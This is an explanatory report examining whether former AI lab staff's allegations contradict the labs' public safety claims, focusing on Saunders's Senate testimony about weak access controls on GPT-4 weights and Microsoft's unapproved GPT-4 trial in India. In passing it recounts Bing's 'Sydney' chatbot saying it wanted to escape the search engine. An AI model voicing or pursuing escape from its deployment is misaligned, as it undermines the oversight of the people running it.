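# Former AI lab staff who say public safety claims did not match internal practice

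## What former staff allege and how such claims can be checked

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. California law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also took in more than $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

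AI labs warn the public that their products could do great harm, and they publish accounts of how they guard against it. Since 2024, a number of former employees, most of them from OpenAI, and one former member of OpenAI's board have said that such accounts did not match internal practice. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised the issue in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

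### What the labs say in public

Some public safety statements describe what has already happened, such as that the company tested a model for a particular danger before release or that an outside organisation took part. Such a statement is true or false on the day the company makes it.

Others are promises about future conduct. On 12 September 2026, for example, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving more access to third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety practice (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A promise is false when made only if the speaker doesn't mean to keep it, but the company can later break it or rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, includes a changelog that runs from version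 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Anyone who accuses a lab of breaking a promise therefore has to show which wording was in force at the time.

Some public safety claims are general assurances. In June 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems". It is hard to think of a fact that would refute this, short of a disaster.

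Some statements are hard to classify. Altman told a Senate committee that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release, and Warren and Trahan quoted the remark in their letter to him. Read strictly, he was saying what companies ought to do, so the statement would have been true even if OpenAI had released a model without testing it. But most listeners would have assumed that OpenAI already met such requirements.

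### Why outsiders can seldom check

The evidence needed to check these claims is held inside the company, in test logs, security tickets, computing budgets and meeting notes. Developers often keep proprietary control over key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific review. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic 5. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the set of companies between the two editions. The index's more relevant finding here is that companies publish plenty of safety test results, but seldom with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test, and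 only some let third parties examine a model before release.

A company's secrecy about its internal practices does not prove that it misled the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more openness but accepts that publishing details of internal safeguards could reveal a company's working methods to competitors or help an attacker get around the safeguards.

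California law now covers some of these statements. Since 1 January 2026, a frontier developer in the state may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not misstate its compliance with its own published safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* includes an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so the ban on misstating that risk would probably not cover a dispute over employment contracts or one user's mental health.

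Outsiders learn less under SB 53 than officials do. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Staff may report certain concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Those reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the public will get an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year. An employee could therefore convince the Attorney General of a valid concern without any outsider learning which company was at fault.

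### Misstatement and wrong priorities

Much of the criticism from former staff is that a company has the wrong priorities. Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities", according to The American Bazaar. His criticism could be entirely correct without OpenAI having misstated anything, since a company can spend too little on safety without ever having claimed to spend more.

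The same goes for most of what Zarkesh (2026) wrote about Anthropic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, about three months after he left the company. He calls its founding premise sincere and credits it with real sacrifices, but objects that it has sped up the race between labs and that its distrust of rivals and of China has hindered cooperation. One exception is his claim that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause its work on capabilities under certain conditions, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a public document.

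Checking an allegation that a company said one thing and did another requires evidence about whether the alleged fact is true and, if so, whether it contradicts what the company had said in public. This differs from a dispute over priorities, which requires an argument about values and forecasts.

A former employee's account can be true without contradicting the lab's public claim. Suppose an invented lab, Northfield, states on its website, "Outside experts test every model before we release it to the public." A former engineer says that two hundred Northfield employees worked with a new model for six weeks before any outside expert saw it, and the company's access logs confirm this. Her account does not contradict the website, because employees are not the public. She may still fairly complain that the statement is misleading, since many readers will have assumed that nobody used a model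 before outside experts had tested it. Suppose instead that Northfield had let a thousand paying customers in one city use the model during those six weeks. The company will call that a trial and most people would call it a release, so whether the website's claim was false depends on what "release" means.

Denials should be sorted the same way, because a company that replies "we kept all our commitments" has answered the second question but not the first.

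### Specific and verifiable claims

An allegation is specific if it names a system, period, number, person or procedure, so that someone could show it to be false. It is verifiable if evidence available to outsiders could confirm or refute it. An allegation can be specific without being verifiable. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, said the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. He said it put nothing in writing. His claim is specific, but outsiders cannot test it unless someone else who was present speaks up. OpenAI replied publicly that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information, which is vaguer than Korbak's accusation.

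Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter of February 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no specifics, as NDTV pointed out in *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026). Without them, nobody can check his claim, so the letter is weak evidence of anything Anthropic did.

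The first public allegations were mostly unspecific. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak duties to share it, but they gave no examples. The same day, the technology newsletter Platformer asked why the charges "feel so thin". The one specific complaint in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* comes from the *New York Times*'s coverage of the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told the *Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied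 this.

Platformer, drawing on the letter itself, suggested that it lacked detail because the signatories had accepted confidentiality terms that barred them from saying more. This is plausible, but someone with nothing specific to report could give the same explanation. One way to check is to see whether the signatories gave more detail once OpenAI loosened its terms, as it had said it would. Some detail did follow when William Saunders, one of the signatories, gave the Senate a much more specific account three months after the letter.

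### Grades of evidence

Findings on the first question, whether a factual claim is true, fall into four classes. A claim is confirmed when the company has admitted it or an authentic document establishes it. It is corroborated when several independent sources support it but there is no admission or document. It is disputed when the company contradicts it and public evidence does not settle the matter. It is uncheckable when only the company's internal records could settle it. A claim can be both disputed and uncheckable. Confirming a factual claim does not establish whether the company misled anyone.

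Behind these classes stands a rough ranking of evidence, strongest first:

1. An admission by the company. It has every reason not to make one, and after it there is usually only the exact wording to argue about.
2. An authentic document, such as a signed contract or an internal email. This is good evidence of what people wrote at the time and weaker evidence that they acted on it.
3. Sworn testimony. A witness who lies risks prosecution, but an honest witness can misremember or repeat hearsay.
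4. Several independent sources. Three people who heard the same rumour count as one.
5. One named person, who at least stakes a reputation.
6. One anonymous person, whose position and motives readers cannot judge.

The order is a rule of thumb. If four engineers separately describe the same failed test, their accounts are stronger evidence than a vague statement under oath. A sworn statement from one witness is also not enough to corroborate a fact, since corroboration takes several sources.

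### Interests on both sides

Former staff may still own shares in the company they criticise, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, and those who lost their shares may hold a grudge. Quartz reported in 2024 that people who refused to sign OpenAI's agreements forfeited their equity. Some former staff join a competitor, as did Leike, who leads safety research at Anthropic. Others work for advocacy groups, whose cause benefits from a scandal. People the company fired also have a reason to defend their own reputations.

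Even an employee with no ulterior motive has seen only part of the company. Zarkesh worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team, a job that may not have shown him what executives discussed. His letter also gives a reason to be cautious about assurances from colleagues who stay. He writes that he was surrounded by people who shared his biases and did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

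The companies have far more money at stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November 2026, in the largest initial offering in history according to Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, a Macedonian report that cites Bloomberg. US regulators require both Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose risks, perhaps existential ones, in a prospectus before listing (Fortune, 2026). A company that has told investors its safeguards work has a strong reason to deny a former employee's account, but also a reason not to deny it falsely, because investors can sue over false statements. A denial is therefore some evidence, and it is stronger evidence in a court filing than in a remark to a reporter.

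### The nine cases

The dates show when the allegations became public, and each line gives the accusers' version. Seven of the nine allegations became public before California's ban on false safety statements took effect.

- May 2024: OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it.
- May 2024: OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power that it had promised in July 2023.
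- June 2024: Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to clear such releases.
- July 2024: OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May.
- September 2024: Weak internal security left OpenAI's most advanced models open to theft by its own engineers, as Saunders told the Senate.
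- April 2025: OpenAI's planned restructuring went against its Charter, the company's published statement of principles, as twelve former employees argued in court.
- October 2025: OpenAI had not shown that it had reduced mental health risks in ChatGPT, as it claimed, according to its former safety researcher Steven Adler.
- February to November 2026: Anthropic gave way on its values and its safety commitments under competitive pressure, according to staff who left.
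- October 2026: OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for speaking up about safety or for working with outside evaluators, weeks after it had promised such evaluators more access.

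## The 2024 Senate testimony and the security of OpenAI's models

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned four former insiders at large AI companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

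Blumenthal put all four witnesses under oath. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the subcommittee had heard many promises from AI executives and would now "start to test those promises", according to *Transcript*, a lightly edited record of the hearing (Hendrix, 2024). One of those executives was Sam Altman, who had testified in May 2023. Much of the witnesses' testimony could not test such promises because it concerned incentives across the industry rather than particular companies' claims.

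### Toner, Mitchell and Harris

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) described a gap between how insiders and outsiders talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she meant AI roughly as smart as a human. She wrote that outsiders often treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat it as a serious goal. According to Toner, many of them think it is achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some think within one to three.

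She did not accuse the companies of hiding this. Her footnotes quote Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that AI could end in catastrophe, so outsiders had heard the warnings and discounted them. She complained that the companies did not take safety as seriously as their own expectations required.

She was more specific about OpenAI. When Blumenthal asked her to explain her remark that internal guardrails are "fragile" when money is at stake, she named two incidents that the press had already reported: Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India and the launch of GPT-4o. Confidentiality obligations limited what she could add.

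Hawley read Toner a passage in which Altman had told the Senate that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and puts robust safety and monitoring systems in place. He asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that what mattered was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A safety team might help shape a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before the launch date with instructions to do its best. The company could say in either case that it had tested the product. Toner said she was describing the industry in general, not an incident at OpenAI.

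Toner had a clear opportunity to call Altman's statement false but did not. This weakens the simplest accusation against OpenAI, that its chief executive told the Senate things that were plainly untrue, but it does not settle whether senators got the wrong impression.

Mitchell's evidence about Google was mainly about careers. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, recalled that staff earned promotions and raises for launching things, and that nobody was promoted for preventing bad headlines. She and her colleagues had invented "model cards", short documents that set out what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. She thought responsible practices might have a better chance at Google if they were something staff could launch. She also told the senators that a company with a responsible-AI team can point to it when politicians ask, but usually excludes the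 team from critical decisions. Her testimony is a first-hand account of Google's culture, but she named no product or decision that an outsider could investigate.

One footnote in her statement is much more specific. Google had written on an official blog that PaLM, one of its language models, had not been trained on parallel sentences in Bengali and English, which made its ability to translate between the two languages impressive. Mitchell doubted this for the general reasons that developers seldom know in detail what their training data contain and that she knows how machine translation works. She did not say that she had examined PaLM's data. A search of the data could show that Google's claim is false, but Google holds the data. The claim also concerned the model's abilities and had little to do with safety.

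Harris made the claim that is easiest to check. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he stated that the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams at Facebook and Meta, where he had worked from 2018 to 2023, no longer existed. Former members or Meta could confirm this. It is less clear what the closures would show, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, and Harris did not cite a statement by Meta that the closures contradicted. Blumenthal, rather than Harris, said that cuts to such teams across the industry contradicted the companies' assurances.

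Harris's larger argument was that voluntary self-regulation is "a myth". In 2018, he said, Facebook chose to show its users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok took the audience for those videos, and Facebook and Instagram now compete with it by offering the same kind. By his account, Facebook did what it had said it would do and lost viewers as a result. This is a good argument for binding rules, which would apply to competitors too, but it isn't evidence that Facebook misled anyone.

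### What Saunders said about OpenAI

Saunders had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, made three claims about the company:

- **Security.** OpenAI did not make internal security a priority, and for long periods hundreds of its engineers could have stolen its most advanced models.
- **Testing.** OpenAI repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour when it tested for dangerous capabilities.
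- **Resources.** The Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get what they needed.

Saunders said OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have allowed him, or hundreds of other engineers, to "bypass access controls" and steal models including GPT-4. Access controls are the rules and software that decide which employees may open or copy which files. His complaint was therefore that staff could get around the company's limits, not that OpenAI had given too many people permission to handle its models.

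According to Hendrix, Saunders told the senators that hundreds of other "employees" could have done this, a broader group than the "engineers" in his written statement. OpenAI had 375 employees in early November 2022, according to a *New York Times* article that Harris attached to his testimony. If the flaws existed then, "hundreds" in either version would have meant most of the company, or close to it.

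Saunders's allegation is more specific than most public allegations about AI labs. He named himself and a group of colleagues, one model, a kind of weakness and a rough duration. But he did not describe the flaw, give dates or say whether anyone had used it. He also did not say whether he had reported it, or whether managers knew of it and left it open. A witness has good reason not to describe a security flaw in public, in case it still exists, but giving a year seems unlikely to have caused harm.

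To steal a model, an engineer has to reach the files and then get a very large amount of data out of the company without anyone stopping him. Saunders could have learned from his daily work that he had access to the files. A security team would know better than an alignment researcher whether copying them would have set off an alarm. Saunders may have known this too, but he did not explain how he would have known.

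When Blumenthal asked about incentives at the companies, Saunders attributed the weak security to OpenAI's organisational goal of "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it would slow researchers down or give them extra work. His explanation makes the claim more plausible, because any research organisation faces this trade-off. It also suggests that OpenAI may have known about its weaknesses and accepted them, which would be worse than failing to notice a bug. But Saunders did not say outright that this happened with the flaws he had in mind.

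### What OpenAI was saying about security

Saunders told the Senate only that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously". A flaw in the access controls would not refute such a general assurance.

A few weeks earlier, in August 2024, Saunders had quoted a firmer statement. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had also complained about the release of GPT-4 in Bing, wrote that OpenAI had claimed to have "strict internal security controls" (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). For the quotation, they linked to Altman's written Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The phrase describes OpenAI's security at the time of that testimony, so one can ask whether it was true.

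Whether Altman's statement was accurate depends on dates that Saunders did not give. OpenAI's staff were already working on GPT-4 in early November 2022, according to the *Times* article, and Saunders left in February 2024. Any flaw that exposed GPT-4 while he was there must therefore have been open at some point between 2022 and February 2024, a period that includes Altman's statement. If hundreds of engineers could get around the controls on GPT-4 in mid-May 2023, "strict" was the wrong word, and the senators who read it were misled. The statement could have been true if OpenAI had fixed one flaw by then and the next had not yet appeared. Saunders spoke of "long periods", so an overlap is fairly likely but not certain.

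OpenAI could reply that "strict" described its rules, and that a flaw in the software enforcing them does not make them lax. This defence would be reasonable if nobody at the company had known about the flaw, but poor if security staff had reported it and managers had delayed the repair to avoid slowing research. Altman's statement could therefore have been an honest mistake or a misleading assurance, depending on what OpenAI knew in May 2023.

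OpenAI also promised future changes to its security. Madry wrote in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the company would set thresholds that trigger changes to its "security, development, and deployment processes". Under such a scheme, a company tightens its security as its models become more dangerous. Weak protection for GPT-4 would have conflicted with what Altman had said about the controls already in place, but it would not have broken this promise if GPT-4 fell below the thresholds.

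### Why the theft of a model matters

A trained model is, in practice, its weights. A thief who copies them needs only enough computers to run the model, not the researchers, the data or most of the computing power that went into producing it. While a model runs on OpenAI's own computers, the company can guard against misuse by watching for dangerous requests, closing accounts or withdrawing the model, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

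The company also cannot get a stolen copy of its model back. Harris made the same point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. He told the senators that after one company removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a public repository, other versions remained online and people uploaded dozens more. A spy would probably keep a stolen model to himself, so theft need not lead to that kind of spread, but the owner would be no more able to recall the copy.

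Saunders's main worry was theft by a foreign government. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI would have to secure its most capable systems so that nobody could steal them "before we figure out what they can do". He described a standoff in which the United States and another country both have a system that neither fully understands, and each fears that the other will use it. He also answered those who oppose regulation because they fear losing a race with China, arguing that a country cannot keep a lead in building models if it doesn't guard them carefully.

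The number of engineers also matters, even if every one of them was honest, because an outside attacker can take over an employee's account without recruiting the employee. If hundreds of accounts could be used to reach the weights, the attacker has hundreds of targets.

Stealing GPT-4 would probably have hurt OpenAI commercially more than it endangered the public. Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that the failures they listed had not caused catastrophic harm. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. On this view, GPT-4 matters as evidence of the company's habits. At the hearing, Saunders estimated at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. He said that he and others who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time.

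Guarding weaker models less closely than stronger ones is partly defensible, because strict controls on every experiment would slow research, including research on safety. But a company may not know how dangerous a model is until it has trained and tested it, and by then the weights already exist. Hundreds of engineers would also need time to change their working habits, and someone could copy the weights before they did. If OpenAI had deliberately chosen light protection for GPT-4, it should not have described its controls to the Senate as strict.

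### The 2023 intrusion, a fired colleague and the SB 1047 letter

None of the other public evidence about OpenAI's security in those years concerns the flaw Saunders described, though some of it makes his account more believable.

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, which the company had not disclosed to the public. The intrusion shows that at least one internal system was vulnerable to unauthorised access during the period Saunders was talking about. It does not show that the models were poorly protected, because companies do not keep model weights in a messaging system. Saunders's claim was also about insiders getting around controls, not an outsider breaking in.

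The episode bears more directly on how much outsiders can learn about a lab's security. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's own announcements would have thought its record on intrusions was better than it was until a newspaper reported otherwise. The absence of any announced theft of GPT-4 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody stole it, though it is not evidence that somebody did.

Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had written an internal memo about the company's security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He linked his dismissal to the memo, which OpenAI denied. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the company had fired a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices". They did not name him but linked to a *Business Insider* article about an interview in which he discussed the firing.

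The reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal remains disputed, but it would not settle whether Saunders was right. If OpenAI fired him over the memo, that would be a serious matter for anyone who wants employees to speak up, but it would not show that an engineer could have copied GPT-4, because managers can punish someone for a mistaken complaint. The memo might also have described real weaknesses even if OpenAI had a sound, unrelated reason to fire him. The important evidence for checking Saunders's claim is what the memo said about access to the weights and whether the company's security staff agreed with it at the time.

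Saunders and Kokotajlo sent their letter to California's governor and legislative leaders on 22 August 2024, less than four weeks before the hearing. They wrote in support of SB 1047, a state bill that OpenAI had lobbied against. The bill would have made AI developers publish a safety and security protocol. It would also have protected staff who told the state's Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set consequences for companies that misled the public in a way that led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The two men argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to do most of this, and that its opposition cast doubt on how committed it was to doing so.

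Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted the phrase about strict controls with "a major security breach", a "series of other internal security concerns" and the firing of their colleague. They linked to press reports for the breach and the firing, so their letter is not a separate source for either. The "other internal security concerns" may well include the flaws that Saunders described to the Senate soon afterwards. If so, Saunders gave the same evidence in the letter and the testimony, but in more detail and under oath the second time. Kokotajlo's signature would add weight if he had seen the access flaws himself, but he does not claim in the letter that he had.

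Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team and had been Saunders's manager, offers slightly more support for Saunders's account. In the posts he wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, part of which Blumenthal read out at the hearing, he named security among the problems that deserved much more of the company's effort. He was senior enough to know, and he wrote this months before Saunders testified. But his view that the company should do more about security does not confirm that its engineers could steal GPT-4.

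Saunders is the only person who has publicly described the flaw in the access controls, although several others had doubts about OpenAI's security and at least one intruder got into its messaging. It seems more likely than not that he could have reached the weights as he said, because he was testifying under oath about his own access and did not go so far as to claim that anyone had taken anything. His figure of "hundreds" and his assumption that a thief would have got away with it are less well supported.

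### OpenAI's assurances and the records that would settle the claim

On 22 July 2024, before the hearing, five senators wrote to Altman about reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they asked, among other things, how the company identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. OpenAI answered at the end of the month, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company sought to reassure them of its commitment to safety. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process".

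Kwon wrote seven weeks before Saunders testified, so his sentence cannot be a reply to the claim about access controls. It is also another general assurance, and an effective denial would have to be as specific as the allegation. For example, OpenAI could state how many people could reach GPT-4's weights in 2023, or that its security team had investigated and found no such flaw. TechTarget's report on the hearing, *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, included Saunders's security claim but no response from the company.

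Saunders expected OpenAI to say that it was improving. Press reports have since described tighter internal access at the company, but they neither confirm nor refute what he said about the period before February 2024. OpenAI had good reasons to tighten access whether or not he was right, because its models were becoming more valuable and more capable. The reports would support his account only if they linked a specific fix to a specific flaw and gave the date when the flaw first appeared.

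OpenAI's own files could probably settle most of the matter in an afternoon, provided that it has kept them:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Was there a flaw, and for how long? | Security tickets and reports of test break-ins, with the dates on which staff opened and closed them |
| How many people could have used it? | The history of staff permissions on the systems that stored the weights |
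| Did anyone use it? | Logs of who opened or copied the weight files, and of large transfers out of the company |
| Did managers know? | Aschenbrenner's memo, the replies to it, and any written decision to put off a repair |

The access logs may be the least conclusive evidence. A lack of suspicious copying in them is reassuring only if the flaw did not also let an engineer switch off or edit the logs. The tickets are better evidence, because security staff write them for their own use and have no reason to make the company look good. A ticket that was open on 16 May 2023 and described a way around the controls on GPT-4 would confirm Saunders's claim and contradict Altman's statement to the Senate.

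For now, outsiders cannot check the security claim. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share their models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, for testing before and after release. Toner and Mitchell both welcomed the agreement when Senator Alex Padilla asked about it. Evaluators can learn what a model can do by questioning it, but such testing would not have shown them who at the company could have copied it.

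Two of the witnesses suggested ways to inspect a company more closely without publishing its secrets. Toner proposed a system in which companies could show confidential information to independent auditors, who could check whether the companies were being truthful. Mitchell suggested that government staff could work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement. Either approach would suit a claim like this one, because the public needs to know whether the flaw existed and how long it lasted, but not how it worked.

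## GPT-4 in India and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

Only OpenAI could confirm what Saunders said about its security. Kokotajlo's June 2024 allegation about GPT-4 in Bing was confirmed, partly because it also involved Microsoft. Microsoft first denied the allegation, then admitted that it had used an early version of the model in India before the model had safety approval.

The admission establishes that the test happened. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on what it had said in public about testing GPT-4.

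### What Altman told the Senate about GPT-4

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) gave senators much the same assurance about testing that Hawley later read out to Toner. As an example, he said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it publicly in March 2023.

Outside specialists had taken part in "red teaming", which means deliberately looking for ways to make a model misbehave. They helped OpenAI find possible problems with invented facts, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman added that OpenAI releases its models "cautiously and gradually", to larger and larger groups and with substantial safeguards.

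Six months before March 2023 is September 2022, so by Altman's account OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 in the last months of 2022.

OpenAI had also publicly described its methods in March 2022. Warren and Trahan cited that statement in their letter to Altman as evidence that the company already treated risk analysis before deployment as standard practice. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was committed to safety research even when this conflicted with commercial usefulness.

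### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. It is separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which removed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. In a July 2024 letter to senators, Jason Kwon wrote that the Deployment Safety Board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group only reviewed reports on what a model could do and made recommendations.

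Both companies took part in the board, but the public knew little else about it. Warren and Trahan did not name its members in their letter. They asked Altman for details that Kwon's letter had evidently not included: what the threshold was, how the board reached its decisions, who the key decision-makers were and which of them could veto a release.

The two companies needed a joint body because Microsoft could have the models themselves. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside the two companies. Other companies could use those models only through OpenAI's service. Microsoft could build them into its products directly, so OpenAI probably depended on Microsoft to respect the approval process.

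### The allegation, the denial and the admission

On 4 June 2024, the day of the open letter, the *New York Times* published a cautiously worded allegation by Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division. As Platformer quoted it, "some employees believed" that Microsoft had skipped proper testing. Kokotajlo was therefore passing on what colleagues thought, and readers that day had only his account and Microsoft's denial.

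Some of the background had been public for more than a year. In February 2023 the *Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation with Bing's new chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have come across the chatbot months earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The spokesperson did not say which models Microsoft had used in India by 2022, so many readers would have concluded that GPT-4 was not one of them.

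Microsoft changed its account after the *Times* published Kokotajlo's allegation. By 8 August 2024, Warren and Trahan were referring to "Microsoft's admission" that people in India had used an early GPT-4 before it had passed the safety review. They cited the *Times* article of 4 June for both the denial and the reversal, so the newspaper must have updated it after Platformer reported the denial.

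The central fact is confirmed because Microsoft, which ran the test, admitted it. Microsoft's first denial was wrong, but the reversal does not show whether the company knew that at the time. A press officer who relied on its 2023 statement could have believed that the Indian tests involved only older models. Or somebody at Microsoft may have known the denial was false and hoped the story would go away.

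Two weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote, Kokotajlo and Saunders stated without hedging in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They linked to the *Times* as their source, so the letter adds their support for the claim but no new evidence.

### Why outsiders could check it

Kokotajlo alleged that a specific event had happened, and he named the model, product and company involved. When Jan Leike resigned, he complained more generally that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI could always answer that by pointing to some safety work.

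The flaw Saunders described was also a definite fact, but a flaw that nobody exploits leaves no trace outside the company. The Indian test left traces because members of the public had used the chatbot, and some had complained about it. Staff at two companies also knew which model it ran on, so Microsoft could not be sure that a false denial would go undetected. Reporters could ask Microsoft about the model, and Microsoft had less reason than OpenAI to protect OpenAI's reputation for careful testing.

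The public traces made the denial harder to maintain, but outsiders could not have confirmed the allegation without Microsoft's cooperation. Users in India could describe how the chatbot behaved but could not see which model was answering them, and the Deployment Safety Board's approvals were not public.

### Whether the test contradicts Altman's testimony

OpenAI can defend Altman's account in several ways. Microsoft ran the test, and Altman was describing what OpenAI does. The test in India used an early version of GPT-4, while he was talking about the version OpenAI released in March 2023. A trial is also arguably not a release. Altman had also told senators that OpenAI extends access gradually, and a limited trial in one country could count as an early step.

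Together these probably make the testimony literally true, but they don't explain why Altman left out the Indian test when he offered GPT-4 as a model of careful release. A senator who read about six months of testing would have assumed that ordinary people did not use GPT-4 until the testing was over. Some had unknowingly used an early version that lacked the required approval, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation.

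The omission is worse if Altman knew about the test when he testified. Two accounts suggest that OpenAI knew. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker*, after more than 100 interviews, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. A book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey includes the complaint that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about it, which makes sense only if he knew. Neither account establishes what he was thinking in May 2023. He may have considered the test Microsoft's mistake and irrelevant to a description of OpenAI's methods. On the public evidence, his testimony on this point was incomplete in a way that favoured OpenAI, but not false.

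### Microsoft's breach and OpenAI's responsibility

Bing was Microsoft's product, and Microsoft decided to run the test. If OpenAI did advise against it, the initial breach was Microsoft's. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in their letter that GPT-4 had been deployed in violation of OpenAI's procedures, and they listed this among the reasons not to trust OpenAI, but they did not say who had deployed it.

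OpenAI still bears some responsibility because it had agreed to an approval process that Microsoft could ignore. Altman assured the Senate that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors and did not control the company, but the problem in this case was that Microsoft could release OpenAI's most advanced model to the public against OpenAI's advice.

Once OpenAI knew that Microsoft had skipped the board, it could have demanded that Microsoft stop, restricted access to later versions or asked for a binding rule. If it did nothing, it accepted that Microsoft could skip the board again. Warren and Trahan asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its review process after the Indian test, and requested "a detailed accounting" of every time its products had bypassed safety protocols. An answer about the review process would show whether OpenAI treated the episode as a breach or as an embarrassment.

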